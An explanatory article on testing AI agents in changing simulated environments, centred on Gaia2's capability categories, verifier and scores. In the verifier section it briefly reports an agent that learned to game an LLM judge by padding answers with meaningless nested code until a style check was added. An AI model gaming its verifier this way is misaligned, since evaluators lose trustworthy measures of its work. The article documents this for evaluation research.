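# Capability taxonomies for evaluating autonomous agents in dynamic sandboxes

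## How an agent is tested in a simulated world that changes

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads what has happened so far, calls a piece of software, reads the result and picks the next step. Companies use such agents to answer customers, repair code and manage calendars. Before trusting an agent with that work, evaluators usually test it in a sandbox, an isolated simulated environment whose state they can set, record and reset. Mistakes in a sandbox harm nobody, and evaluators can give different agents exactly the same task.

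Most sandboxes don't change on their own while the agent works, but real inboxes and warehouses do. Some evaluators have therefore built dynamic sandboxes, whose contents, tools or rules change during a test or between tests. They also want more than a single score, because different failures need different fixes. An agent that fails half its tasks may be bad at calling tools, or it may call tools well but fail to notice that a customer has just cancelled an order. A capability taxonomy lists such abilities and gives a rule for deciding which tasks or failures count towards each.

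### One task, step by step

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark set on a simulated smartphone, gives a small example. A user tells the agent to ask his mother for the family's streaming password. The agent looks through his messages, writes to her in the Chats app and reports that it has done so. The user then tells it to pass the password on to his father as soon as it arrives. The agent searches for her answer in Chats, where it sent the request, but she answers by email.

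The phone has twelve apps and 101 tools. A tool is a function that the agent can call with arguments, such as one that searches the inbox for a word. The state is everything the apps hold at a given moment. Searching the inbox is a read action because it leaves the state unchanged, while sending a message is a write action because it changes the state. In the password task, the agent can read any number of times but needs to make only four writes: the message to the mother, the message to the father, and a report to the user after each of his two requests.

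The scaffold is the program that connects the model to the phone. It passes observations to the model, carries out its tool calls and decides when to stop. Froger and colleagues use a plain scaffold, which starts each step by inserting any queued notifications into the text that the model reads. The model then writes a short thought and one tool call, and the scaffold executes the call and adds the result to the text for the next step. After each step, the scaffold checks whether the run should end. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task, and its recorded steps make up the trajectory.

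The mother's email is an environment event, meaning a change made by the simulation rather than the agent. The task's writer schedules it in advance, at a fixed time or relative to another event. The agent learns of it through a notification if the evaluator's settings allow one. Under Gaia2's default setting, the agent is notified of new emails, messages and calendar changes; under the quietest, it is notified only of what the user says. The choice of setting changes the test quite a lot. With a notification, the agent in the example stops searching Chats, opens the email and sends the password to the father. Without one, it would have to check the inbox unprompted, which is more a test of initiative than of reaction.

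*ARE* (2025), Meta Superintelligence Labs' paper on the platform underneath Gaia2, explains how the simulated clock works. Simulated time continues while the model generates text, so a slow model may still be composing its next search when the email arrives. The clock stops only between turns, while the agent waits for the user. If the agent calls a tool that waits, the simulation jumps from event to event, and hours of simulated time pass in minutes. The environment behaves identically every time if it has the same starting state and the same random seed, a number that fixes its chance elements, but the agent does not. An email due one minute into the search will arrive when a fast agent is on its fifth chat and a slow one is on its first.

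The last part is the verifier, the program that decides whether the run succeeded. Gaia2 checks each turn as it ends and, wherever the verifier has a reference solution, starts the next turn only if the previous one passed. An agent that never wrote to the mother therefore fails before it receives any email to react to.

### Three kinds of change

Without the scheduled email, the password task would fit the older design, in which the environment changes only when the agent acts. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), an agent serves shoppers and air passengers played by a second language model. The customer can raise something new, but only in reply to the agent, and the database changes only through tool calls. In slides for a 2026 conference talk, Froger and colleagues put several other well-known benchmarks in the same group, including SWE-bench, in which agents try to repair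 real software. In such an environment, the mother's email would have to be in the inbox from the start or result from one of the agent's own calls.

Gaia2 adds events that happen during a run. Its launch post, Hugging Face's *Gaia2 and ARE* (2025), gives the simple example of an email that reaches the inbox after two minutes. As just described, the drawback of timing events by the clock is that they reach different agents at different points in their work. Zeng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Async-RBench*, avoid this by tying arrival to progress. Their main agent hands subtasks to subagents and keeps working, and a controller holds back each subagent's result until the main agent has, say, received an earlier report or produced a certain file. They also ran the same tasks with all results delivered together once every subagent had finished. All nine agents they tested succeeded less often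 when results came in one by one, 26.0% of the time on average against 29.7%. The gap is small, but it suggests that the way results arrive adds difficulty separate from their content.

A sandbox can also change between runs, when its builders release a new version of its tools and data. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Stay Still*, generate such versions automatically from a starting version. They represent the environment as a graph whose nodes are data fields and whose links include the tools that lead from one field to another. A program then edits the graph by adding a capability, adding a shortcut that replaces several calls with one, or removing something. Each new version keeps everything in the previous one that the edit did not touch, so an evaluator can trace a change in score to a known change in the tools. On the simulated phone, a new version might drop the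 tool that searches Chats and offer one that searches every messaging app at once.

The remaining option is to keep the tools and vary the starting contents. *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) has 116 task templates for real Android apps, and a random seed fills in the names, dates and files each time. The same agent scored 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2% under three seeds. The seeds don't explain all of that spread, since the agent's results also varied when the seed stayed fixed. But on a subset of tasks run twenty times each way, results varied more when the seed changed, and the agent solved some tasks fairly often under other seeds that had looked impossible under one. Scores have since risen, and *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) reports 100% on AndroidWorld.

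A stronger reason to vary the starting state is that a high score on a fixed one can't rule out memorisation. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) recorded successful runs by a frontier model and wrote a script of about one megabyte that repeats the same clicks and keystrokes without reading the screen. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks with fixed starting states, the script scored 71.1% and the model 70.6%. On MobileWorld, the script scored 41.5% and the model 32.7%. On their own benchmark, DigiWorld, which varies the data, the visual theme and the opening screen, the script scored 6.9% and the model 45.7%. These results don't prove that any real agent has memorised OSWorld.

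The meaning of "static" in this literature depends on the kind of change an author cares about. Froger and colleagues use it for environments where nothing happens unless the agent acts. Li and colleagues use it to mean that the tools and data fields are fixed, so a phone whose inbox fills up during the run would still count as static. D'Oro and colleagues use it for tasks that always begin from the same state.

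### Where the capability labels come from

Evaluators can build a taxonomy in one of two ways. They can choose the categories before any agent runs, as Froger and colleagues did when they picked seven capabilities and had people write or adapt tasks for each. They can also run agents first and sort the failures, as Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) did to produce the five levels in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*.

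Suppose the agent in the password task never opens the email. If the task's writer filed the task under adapting to new events, the failure lowers the agent's adaptability score, whatever the cause. But the agent might have read the notification, tried to open the email and got the tool's arguments wrong. Someone who sorts failures afterwards can see that and file the run under tool use, so labels inferred from failures are closer to what went wrong. They are also harder to reproduce than labels chosen in advance, because two readers may judge the cause differently and the categories depend on which agents failed and at what.

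### Three ways to judge a run

The simplest verifier checks only the final answer. This works well for questions with a short correct answer but badly for tasks that are supposed to change the environment. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the standard example of an agent that ends by telling the customer the flight is booked when the database contains no reservation.

In τ-bench, Yao and colleagues count a run as a pass if the final database is identical to the one correct outcome and the agent's replies contain the required facts. This method is attractive because the agent may take any route, but it requires each task to have only one correct outcome. To check this for the retail tasks, they ran each one more than forty times and examined those with low success rates for ambiguous instructions. They also point out that the method can miss policy violations. An agent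 that returns an item without first getting the customer's explicit confirmation breaks the shop's policy but still leaves the database in the right state.

Gaia2's verifier compares the agent's write actions with a reference solution, which is the smallest set of writes that completes the task, along with the order in which dependent writes must occur. It first checks that the agent used each writing tool the same number of times as the reference. Then it tries to pair every reference write with one of the agent's. Identifiers such as email IDs must match exactly, while a language model judges whether free text is equivalent. Each write must also come after those it depends on and, where timing matters, fall within a set window. The verifier ignores read actions, so it doesn't restrict how widely the agent can search.

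Some variants of the password run show where the methods part company.

| What the agent does | Final answer | Final state | Sequence of writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the password to the father and reports it | pass | pass | pass |
| Reports it without sending anything | pass | fail | fail |
| Sends it to an uncle, deletes that message without trace, then sends it to the father | pass | pass | fail |
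| Sends it to the father through a different app from the reference | pass | fail | fail |

The uncle's case is the best argument for checking writes, because he may well have read the message. Froger and colleagues make the same point about agents that do damage and then repair it. The last row is the argument against checking writes. If the user didn't care which app the agent used, it is wrong to fail the run over that choice, so the people who write Gaia2 tasks have to state preferences that a real user might leave unsaid.

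Gaia2's verifier agreed with the human label on 98% of 450 hand-labelled runs. A language model given all the actions and criteria at once agreed on 72%, and its errors were mostly passing runs that should have failed. Gaia2's structured verifier still contains a language model, which can be fooled. When Froger and colleagues used an early version of the verifier to train an agent, the agent learned to fill its answers with meaningless nested code that the language model accepted. They stopped this by adding a style check.

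All of these verdicts cover a whole run or turn. Zeng and colleagues also score the response to a single event. Half the score is for process, which covers whether the agent changed what the event required, kept valid work, avoided forbidden changes and rechecked the result. The other half is for the outcome. In one run, an agent added late requirements to a research proposal and kept the original goals but never checked the revision. The check for forbidden changes didn't apply, so the agent earned two thirds of the process marks and all of the outcome marks, for a score of 83.3 out of 100. With this kind of scoring, an agent can get credit for handling the mother's email properly even if it later botches something unrelated.

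### One attempt, or eight in a row

Language models give different outputs on different occasions, so a single run says little. The usual headline figure is pass@1, the share of tasks solved in a single attempt, averaged over repeated runs. Yao and colleagues introduced a stricter one, pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the probability that an agent solves the same task in all of $k$ independent attempts. For an agent with a 90% chance on each attempt at a task,

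$$0.9^8 \approx 0.43,$$

so it solves the task eight times running only about 43% of the time. For a shop that handles the same kind of refund all day, that is arguably the more telling number.

The calculation holds for a single task but doesn't carry over directly to a benchmark average, because tasks differ in difficulty. If an agent always solves nine tasks out of ten and never solves the tenth, its pass@1 and pass^8 are both 90%. With an average pass@1 of 90%, the lowest possible pass^8 is 43%, which occurs only if the agent is equally likely to fail every task. Yao and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4o had a pass@1 of about 61% on the retail tasks. Raising 0.61 to the eighth power gives 2%, but the measured pass^8 was about 25%, so the agent must have been far more reliable on some tasks than on others.

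Estimating pass^k takes many runs. If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ runs at a task, the estimate is

$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes. Nine successes in ten give 20% for $k=8$, and ten in ten give 100%. The estimate is right on average, but one lucky run can move it by 80 points on a single task, so it needs either a lot of runs or a lot of tasks.

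An older measure with a confusingly similar name, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. (Ritchie and colleagues write "pass@k" when they mean τ-bench's measure.) It suits code generation, where a programmer can test several candidates and keep one that works. D'Oro and colleagues object to using it for agents that change the world, and the objection seems right, because a second attempt can't take back a password that the first one sent to the wrong person. They also prove that pass@k equals the expected score of their blind script on a benchmark where each task always starts from the same state and responds identically to the same actions, because the script then succeeds at a task exactly when at least one of the $k$ recorded runs did.

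Pass^k mixes ability with consistency. An agent that always fails scores zero, and one that succeeds at random a third of the time scores close to zero. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by scoring each task as $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate on it. A task that the agent always solves or always fails scores 1, one it solves half the time scores 0, and one it solves 90% of the time scores 0.64. The paper combines this score with measures of how steady an agent's methods and costs are, how well it handles faults and reworded instructions, and how well its stated confidence predicts success. Across 15 models released over 24 months, the combined reliability score improved much less than accuracy.

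## The seven capabilities of Gaia2 and how each is scored

Gaia2's builders fixed their list of capabilities before running any agents, and they weren't the first to do so. HKUST NLP's *AgentBoard* (2024), a benchmark from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, covers nine kinds of task in 1,013 environments, ranging from household robots and games to websites and software tools. *AgentBoard* reports scores for six sub-skills:

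- memory, or using information from much earlier in the run
- planning, or breaking a complex goal into manageable subgoals
- world modelling, or having the knowledge that the task requires
- self-reflection, or making use of feedback from the environment
- grounding, or producing actions that the environment can execute
- spatial navigation, or getting to a location efficiently

Grounding is measured directly, as the percentage of an agent's actions that are valid. It differs from "groundedness", which usually means keeping to the facts that the environment has shown. The other sub-skills are harder to separate. An agent tidying a simulated kitchen could fail because it planned badly, forgot where it left the plates or issued invalid commands.

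*ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) instead names some of its categories after the obstacle in the task. In a State Dependency task, one tool works only after another has put the environment in the right state. For example, the agent can't send a text message until it has switched on the phone's cellular service. In a Canonicalization task, the agent must convert the user's words into a form the tool accepts, such as "next Friday" into a date. In an Insufficient Information task, the agent lacks something it needs and should recognise this instead of guessing. *ToolSandbox* scores a run by milestones, which are intermediate and final states that the run should reach by any route. Lu and colleagues found all three categories hard even for the best models of the time. Gaia2 also builds the difficulty into the task, and its ambiguity category overlaps heavily with Insufficient Information.

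### Ten phones and 1,120 scenarios

A Gaia2 scenario consists of a task, the phone's starting contents, the environment events scheduled during the run and the reference solution. People wrote 800 scenarios, 160 for each of five core capabilities: execution, search, ambiguity, adaptability and time. Froger and colleagues made the other 320 by copying 160 of these, a subset they call Gaia2-mini, once with added noise and once with other agents in place of the apps.

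Ten of the twelve apps resemble those on an ordinary phone: Messages, Chats, email, a calendar, contacts, files, shopping, taxis, flat rentals and a city guide that gives crime rates by postcode. Of the other two, one lets the agent talk to the user, and the other tells the time and lets the agent wait. There are ten versions of the phone, each belonging to a different fictional person, such as a retired French physics professor or a Chinese athlete. According to *ARE*, each version holds at least 400,000 tokens (word fragments) of content, about three times the minimum that tested models had to be able to read at once. The agent therefore usually has to search for what it needs.

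A language model wrote most of this content. It generated the contacts first, so that emails and messages come from people in the phone's contact list. Other details are less consistent, so the times of messages may not fit the owner's calendar, and a photo that a friend mentions may be missing from the files.

Four people create and check each scenario. One writes the user's request and a reference solution, and two others solve the request without seeing anyone else's answer. The fourth compares the three solutions and can confirm the scenario, edit the request or reject it. The builders then ran agents on the scenarios. They treated a scenario as probably too easy if the agents always passed it, and as probably broken if they never did. These runs caught several broken scenarios that the human checks had missed.

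The writers' main instruction was to make each scenario difficult in only one capability. They also had to avoid specialist knowledge, and Hugging Face notes that people should in principle be able to score 100%. The builders tested scenarios on agents and adjusted the difficulty accordingly. In the search category, the writers soon struggled to find questions that the best models couldn't answer. So a gap between an agent's scores in two categories may partly reflect how hard the writers managed to make each one.

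Meta's *Gaia2 and Leaderboard Submission*, the official guide to running the benchmark, gives the seven capabilities equal weight in the overall score. Each scenario in Gaia2-mini therefore counts three times, once in its original category, once with noise, and once with agents in place of apps. The public leaderboard uses scenarios whose reference solutions developers can see, while Meta and Hugging Face keep a separate test set private.

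### Execution and search

Execution scenarios require several write actions, sometimes in a particular order. In one, the user asks the agent to add one year to the recorded age of every contact aged 24 or younger. The agent has to read the contacts, identify those that qualify and edit each one. To pass, it must make every edit in the reference solution and no others, so an agent that misses one contact gets the same score as one that does nothing.

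This all-or-nothing rule makes long scenarios unforgiving. One published execution scenario needs nine writes. If an agent had a 95% chance of getting each write right, independently of the others, it would pass only

$$0.95^9 \approx 0.63,$$

or 63% of the time. A low execution score can therefore come from small slips spread over many steps, and it doesn't have to mean that the agent misunderstood the task.

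Search scenarios require the agent to find information, and their only write action is the message that gives the user the answer. In the sample task, the user asks which city most of his friends live in. The request defines a friend as a contact with whom the user has had at least one private conversation in Chats, so the agent has to combine data from Chats with the cities listed in the contacts. If two cities tie, the agent should name the one that comes first alphabetically.

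Search questions include more detail than a real user would be likely to give, because the verifier needs a single correct answer. For the same reason, the writers had to choose questions with short, easily checked answers that don't require complicated calculation. The agent passes if it sends the right answer before the scenario times out, regardless of what it read along the way. Search probably isolates its capability better than the other core categories do, because an agent that has found the answer has almost nothing left to get wrong.

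The remaining three core categories need a more even mix of reads and writes, and each adds a difficulty of its own.

### Ambiguity

An ambiguity scenario contains a request that is impossible, contradictory or open to several readings. Some requests lack a necessary detail, such as where a taxi should pick the user up. Others ask for something the environment doesn't allow, such as buying an item that is out of stock. Still others have several valid answers, and choosing the wrong one would do some harm. In one scenario, the user refers to a conversation by a title that several conversations in Chats share.

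The agent should do every part of the task that is clear and then tell the user about the part that isn't. The sample task asks for an hour of yoga at six every evening from 16 to 21 October and tells the agent to ask about any conflicts. If the user already had a dentist's appointment at six on the 18th, the reference solution would contain five calendar entries and a message about the clash. An agent that booked all six evenings would fail because it created one entry too many.

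An agent that asks about the 18th before booking anything also fails, because these scenarios have a single turn, which ends when the agent writes to the user, and the five clear bookings are still missing at that point. Many people would consider it reasonable to ask first. Gaia2 never tests what the agent does with the user's answer, because the user doesn't reply.

The bigger limitation is that the writers had to tell the agent, in the request itself, to look for ambiguities and report them. Froger and colleagues give a sensible reason: users differ in how often they want an assistant to interrupt them. But the instruction removes much of what people usually mean by handling ambiguity, because the agent doesn't have to decide whether a doubt is worth raising. It only has to find the problem it has been told to look for. In the yoga task, that means searching six days of a calendar for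 clashes.

An agent that reports problems all the time must still identify the right problem to score well on ambiguity. The habit would also hurt it in the execution category, where a needless question ends the turn before the work is done. The ambiguity score is therefore best read alongside the execution score.

### Adaptability

In Gaia2's adaptability scenarios, the new information is always a consequence of something the agent did earlier, such as a reply to its email or the cancellation of a taxi it booked. Every scenario has the same four steps:

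1. The user gives the agent a task.
2. The agent carries it out and reports to the user.
3. An environment event changes the situation.
4. The agent revises what it did.

In their conference talk, Froger and colleagues gave the example of a user who asks an agent to schedule a call with Kaitlyn tomorrow at nine and one with Adelaide on Friday at eight, and to email them the details. The user adds that the agent should update the calendar if either of them reschedules, and email to ask for another time if either cancels. It should also cancel any call that creates a conflict and notify the attendees. The agent books the calls, sends the emails and reports back. Adelaide then cancels, and Kaitlyn moves her call to Friday at nine. The agent now has to remove the outdated entries, check the new time for conflicts, add Kaitlyn's call to the calendar and email Adelaide to ask for another time.

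The writers had to state what the agent may do if something changes, without giving away the exact steps. They also added distractors, events that look relevant but should not change the agent's plan. To pass, the agent must perform the correct write actions both before and after the change.

As with ambiguity, the agent is prepared for the difficulty. It knows from the request that Kaitlyn may reschedule and what to do if she does, and under the default settings a notification alerts it to her email. The task is then mostly to carry out a conditional instruction correctly while ignoring the distractors. That ability is useful, but narrower than coping with a change that nobody mentioned.

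A further problem comes from the rule, familiar from the password task, that a failed turn ends the scenario. If the agent puts Adelaide's call on the wrong day, the run stops before either woman has replied, and the failure still lowers the adaptability score. The probability of passing is

$$P(\text{pass}) = P(\text{first turn}) \times P(\text{adapts} \mid \text{first turn passed}).$$

An agent that passes the first turn in 60% of runs and then adapts in 70% of those gets a category score of 42%. An agent that passes the first turn in 84% of runs and then adapts in only half of those also scores 42%, even though it is much worse at adapting. Reporting the two rates separately would largely solve this problem, and the data is already available because the verifier judges each turn.

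Stopping early has a practical justification. The writers planned Kaitlyn's message as a reply to an email from the agent, and that email's identifier doesn't exist until the agent sends it. The verifier supplies the identifier by matching the agent's email to the one in the reference solution, which it can't do if the agent never wrote to her.

### Time

A time scenario contains at least one write action that the agent must perform at a particular moment. The trigger may be the clock or an event, and the action may happen once or repeatedly, which gives four types of task.

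| | Once | Repeatedly |
|---|---|---|
| **Clock** | Send Jo a reminder in two minutes if she hasn't replied | Delete new emails every minute for four minutes |
| **Event** | Buy red running shoes when size 6 is available for under $100 | For two minutes, delete every email that mentions "Black Friday" as it arrives |

Unlike in adaptability scenarios, the event can be independent of the agent's actions. For example, a shop may restock the shoes even if the agent never contacted it. The scenario writers could combine the four types, but they had to state the timing precisely, add distractors and keep each scenario solvable within five minutes. *ARE* explains that the time limit makes scenarios easier to write and evaluate. The category therefore covers reactions over seconds and minutes, so it doesn't test whether an agent would remember a task days later.

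An action passes the timing check if it falls between 5 seconds before and 25 seconds after the time set in the reference solution. The verifier measures that time from the preceding step on which the action depends. If the agent should order a taxi three minutes after sending some messages, it may do so between 175 and 205 seconds after sending them. The verifier checks timing only where the reference delay is longer than one second, so writers give an action that should happen "immediately" a delay of two seconds, which allows the agent up to 27 seconds to act.

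Simulated time includes the time a model spends generating text, so an agent can understand a deadline and still miss it. To reduce the effect of server problems, the simulation pauses while it waits for the model, then advances the clock by the model's generation time, excluding time lost to repeated server errors. In a separate "instant" setting, every action takes one second, which lets evaluators separate an agent's decisions from its speed. The standard time score uses the more realistic clock based on generation time, so it reflects both.

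The scaffold also affects scores. The standard one makes a single tool call per step, but some scenarios require several actions within the same short window. *ARE* notes that this can make a scenario very hard or even impossible to pass, however good the model is.

### Noise and other agents

The two remaining categories modify scenarios from all five core categories. Noise scenarios test whether an agent can still complete tasks when tools are unreliable and irrelevant events keep occurring. One example reuses the adaptability scenario in which the user's friend Kaida may suggest viewing a different property, but adds tool errors and messages from other people.

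By default, tools fail at random with a probability of 10%. If that risk applies to every call, an agent that makes twenty calls has about an 88% chance of at least one failure. The program may also change a tool's description or argument format. Ten irrelevant events occur every minute by default, so a five-minute scenario has about fifty. Some of them, such as new emails, also trigger notifications.

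These scenarios need no new solutions because the correct write actions stay the same. Kaida still wants the same viewing, however many unrelated emails arrive. The condition for passing is therefore the same as in the original scenario.

In agent-to-agent scenarios, the main agent loses access to the apps' tools. Instead, each app has its own agent, which starts when it receives a subtask, uses the app's tools and sends back a report. To find the city where most of the user's friends live, the main agent might ask the Chats agent for everyone with a private conversation and then pass those names to the Contacts agent. The main agent sees only their reports, not the results of their tool calls, so it has to phrase each request carefully and notice when an answer is incomplete. The condition for passing is again the same as in the original scenario.

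The Agent2Agent category is meant to measure how well the main agent divides up a task and coordinates the other agents. But by default, the same model runs both the main agent and the app agents. If the Contacts agent misreads a city, the main agent's score drops even if its request was clear. An evaluator can use different models for the two roles to see which role causes the failures.

Scores for noise and collaboration also depend on how hard the original scenarios are. Both categories modify the 160 scenarios in Gaia2-mini, which has 32 from each core category, so an agent that always fails time scenarios can't score above 80% in either. Measuring the effect of noise requires comparing an agent's noise score with its score on the same 160 scenarios without noise, because a comparison with its average over all 800 would also reflect differences between the scenarios.

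### The verifier, check by check

All seven categories use the verifier that judged the password task. Another of Gaia2's sample tasks shows how the verifier's checks work together. The user wants the agent to message each colleague he is meeting today and ask who will order the taxi. If nobody answers within three minutes, the agent should order one itself. Suppose there are two colleagues, Ana and Ben. The reference solution would have four writes: a message to each of them, the taxi order 180 seconds later and a report to the user. The taxi order depends on both messages, which are independent of each other.

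In a run that passes, the agent looks up the meeting and the colleagues' details, messages Ben after 40 seconds and Ana after 50, and then waits. Neither replies. The agent orders the taxi at 4:02 and tells the user.

The verifier compares tool counts before it looks at any content. The agent sent two chat messages, placed one taxi order and made one report, which matches the reference solution. If the agent had sent Ana a second message to correct a typo, the run would have failed at this step. By default, however, the software tolerates one extra message to the user, according to the verifier's documentation, Meta's *Judge System for Scenario Validation*.

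*Arguments.* The verifier then tries to match each reference write to one of the agent's writes. For the message to Ana, it checks only chat messages that it hasn't already matched. It rejects the one to Ben because the conversation identifier doesn't match exactly. The message to Ana has the right identifier, so the verifier then checks the wording. It can accept text identical to the reference immediately. Otherwise, the language model compares the two messages in the context of the task.

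Meta divides this judgement into smaller checks that vary by tool. Some cover the tone and the signature, while others reject text with an unfilled placeholder such as "[Your Name]". A special check for taxis takes the user's address into account. Even in exact comparison, the software can treat two lists as equal when only their order differs.

*Dependencies.* The agent messaged Ben before Ana. The reference solution may list the messages the other way round, but this doesn't matter because neither depends on the other. The agent ordered the taxi after sending both messages, as required.

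To check timing, the verifier measures the delay from the later message, which the agent sent at 0:50. That makes the permitted window 3:45 to 4:15, so the order at 4:02 is on time.

*Completeness.* Every reference write now has a partner, so the run passes.

A second agent does the same until the three minutes are up, then spends half a minute reasoning about which taxi is the default and places the order at 4:25. The tool counts, arguments and dependencies are correct, but the order is ten seconds too late. The verifier therefore cannot match it to an action in the reference solution, and the whole scenario fails.

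The verifier records why it rejected each possible match. The documentation lists the reasons as a broken dependency, an action already paired with another, and a rejected tool call. Lateness has no separate entry, so an evaluator may have to check the times in the trajectory to distinguish a late taxi from a wrong one.

The documentation also differs from the published benchmark on the window, with default settings that allow an action up to 10 seconds early instead of 5. A taxi ordered 172 seconds after the messages would pass under those settings and fail under the published rule. The difference probably matters little for most agents, which are more often late than early, but comparing time scores from different sources requires knowing which settings produced them.

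### What a category score can isolate

Froger and colleagues describe the core categories as dominant "flavors" rather than strictly separate dimensions. A time scenario often also requires searching and several writes, as the taxi task does. The researchers considered adding a category for combinations of capabilities, but in early experiments, scenarios that artificially combined three or more felt unnatural and gave no clear signal. They decided that ordinary tasks already overlap enough.

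This is a reasonable choice for a benchmark that should resemble real use, but it makes a failure harder to interpret than a pass. An agent that passes the taxi scenario must have found the colleagues, written to them and ordered the taxi on time, whereas one that fails may have been late or may have messaged the wrong Ana. A high time score is therefore good evidence of punctuality in short tasks, but a low score could have several causes. Good execution and search scores would make some of those causes less likely, though those categories use different scenarios.

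Noise and agent-to-agent scenarios allow a cleaner comparison because each has an unmodified original. An evaluator could create a similar comparison for adaptability by removing Adelaide's cancellation and Kaitlyn's change of plan, then checking how often the agent gets the initial bookings right. For ambiguity, the evaluator could remove the dentist appointment from the calendar and check whether the agent books all six yoga sessions without wrongly reporting a conflict.

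*ARE* acknowledges that none of Gaia2's categories explicitly tests memory, decisions over long periods or an agent's ability to improve itself. The paper suggests that evaluators could test memory on the same phones by letting an agent process the contents in advance and then forbidding read actions during the task. The agent would have to perform the correct write actions from what it had stored.

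## What the Gaia2 scores showed

*ARE* reported the first Gaia2 scores in September 2025, and Froger and colleagues added a few models in their 2026 paper. Every model ran in the same plain scaffold and attempted each scenario three times. A run ended when the verifier returned a result, the scenario timed out, the agent took 200 steps, or the trajectory exceeded the model's context window.

The scaffold also discarded the model's private reasoning after each step and kept only its short stated thought and its tool call. The researchers did this to treat all models alike, but they note that it may not suit models such as GPT-5 and Claude, which can carry their reasoning from one tool call to the next. The scores may therefore understate what some models could do in a different scaffold.

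### Scores by capability

GPT-5 has an effort setting that controls how much it reasons before acting. The table compares its highest and lowest settings with Claude 4 Sonnet, which ran without extended thinking. All figures are pass@1 percentages from September 2025.

| Category | GPT-5, high effort | GPT-5, minimal effort | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | 69.2 | 31.9 | 57.9 |
| Search | 79.6 | 26.2 | 59.8 |
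| Ambiguity | 51.9 | 20.6 | 24.2 |
| Adaptability | 40.4 | 19.2 | 38.1 |
| Time | 0.0 | 5.2 | 8.1 |
| Noise | 35.4 | 13.1 | 27.7 |
| Other agents | 17.9 | 11.5 | 27.9 |
| Overall | 42.1 | 18.2 | 34.8 |

GPT-5 at high effort had the best overall score of any model tested. Froger and colleagues describe it as ahead of Sonnet across all categories, but in their table Sonnet scored higher in the categories that test timing and work with other agents. The two models' adaptability scores are too close to tell which is better, since each has a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of 2.2 points. With extended thinking, Sonnet scored 42.1% on adaptability.

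Even those standard errors are probably a bit small. For GPT-5's execution score, the published figure of 2.1 points matches the formula for 480 independent runs:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.692 \times 0.308}{480}} \approx 0.021.$$

But the 480 runs cover only 160 scenarios, and an agent that fails a scenario once is likely to fail it again. If the three runs of each scenario always agreed, the standard error would be 3.7 points. A gap of three or four points between two models is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

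The category scores reveal differences that the overall score hides. Grok-4 and the thinking version of Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, both scored 15.7% overall. Grok-4 got 57.5% on search and 8.8% on execution, while Qwen3 got 36.2% and 28.1%. *ARE* attributes Grok-4's profile to specialisation in search. That may be right, but the researchers also report that xAI's servers often returned empty responses, which made Grok-4's results erratic. Its error margins are also the size expected from a single run per scenario, although Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* lists three runs.

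GPT-5's score on ambiguity tasks rose with more reasoning, from 20.6% at minimal effort to 39.6% at low and 51.9% at high. Asking the user more questions would have ended execution runs early, but GPT-5's execution score rose too, so the improvement doesn't come simply from asking more. Extended thinking raised Sonnet's ambiguity score only from 24.2% to 27.3%. The Gaia2 team wrote in its *Gaia2 Leaderboard Update* (2025), posted on Hugging Face, that it had expected thinking to help more on these tasks.

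The adaptability scores also depend on how often each agent passes the first turn, which the researchers don't report. If, for illustration, agents passed it as often as they pass execution scenarios, GPT-5 would adapt in $40.4/69.2 \approx 58\%$ of the runs that got past the first turn and Sonnet in $38.1/57.9 \approx 66\%$. Sonnet could therefore be better at adapting despite its slightly lower score.

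A separate experiment compares noisy scenarios with unmodified ones, which the main table does not do. Sonnet solved 31.2% of Gaia2-mini without noise, 35.0% with a little, 23.8% at the default level and 8.1% at the highest. Chance could explain much of the variation among the first three figures, but the drop to 8.1% is far too large for that. The drop at the default level would look almost twice as large if it were measured from Sonnet's average over all five core categories (37.6%) instead of its score without noise.

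### When thinking takes time

GPT-5 at high effort failed every scenario in the time category in all three attempts. To find out why, Froger and colleagues reran them in the "instant" setting, where each action takes one simulated second. The score for GPT-5 at high effort rose from 0% to 34.4%, and Sonnet's rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5 at minimal effort, which both respond quickly, gained less.

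Since only the clock changed, this is good evidence about the effect of speed. In about a third of its runs, GPT-5 could work out the right actions and when to take them but was too slow to carry them out. A model that reasons at length can use up the verifier's 25 seconds of leeway on one step. GPT-5's scores on the normal clock fit this explanation, falling from 5.2% at minimal reasoning effort to 2.3% at low and zero at high.

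The experiment provides weaker evidence about how well agents reason about time. GPT-5 still failed about two thirds of its runs when thinking took almost no time, but not necessarily because it misjudged when to act. It also failed 31% of execution runs, where the verifier doesn't normally check timing. An evaluator could separate these causes by rerunning the time scenarios without the timing check. If GPT-5 then passed 40%, timing errors would explain few of its failures on those scenarios, but if it passed 80%, they would explain most of them.

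The instant setting also removes the need for an agent to allow for its own slowness, which is arguably part of reasoning about time. In the taxi task from the previous section, a slow agent could use the three-minute wait to look up the pickup address and settle the details of the order, so that it only had to place the order at the end. Some of the 34 points GPT-5 lost on the normal clock may therefore reflect poor planning as well as slow generation.

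Froger and colleagues call the pattern "inverse scaling", meaning that models with higher execution scores tend to do worse on time. This fits GPT-5's effort settings well but the full set of models less well. Llama 3.3 70B was weak at everything and scored 0.4% on time, while GPT-4o scored only 8.3% on execution but 5.8% on time, slightly more than GPT-5 at any effort setting. Extended thinking didn't hurt Sonnet's time score (8.5% against 8.1%). So a time score near zero can come from a capable but slow model or from one that couldn't have done the task at any speed.

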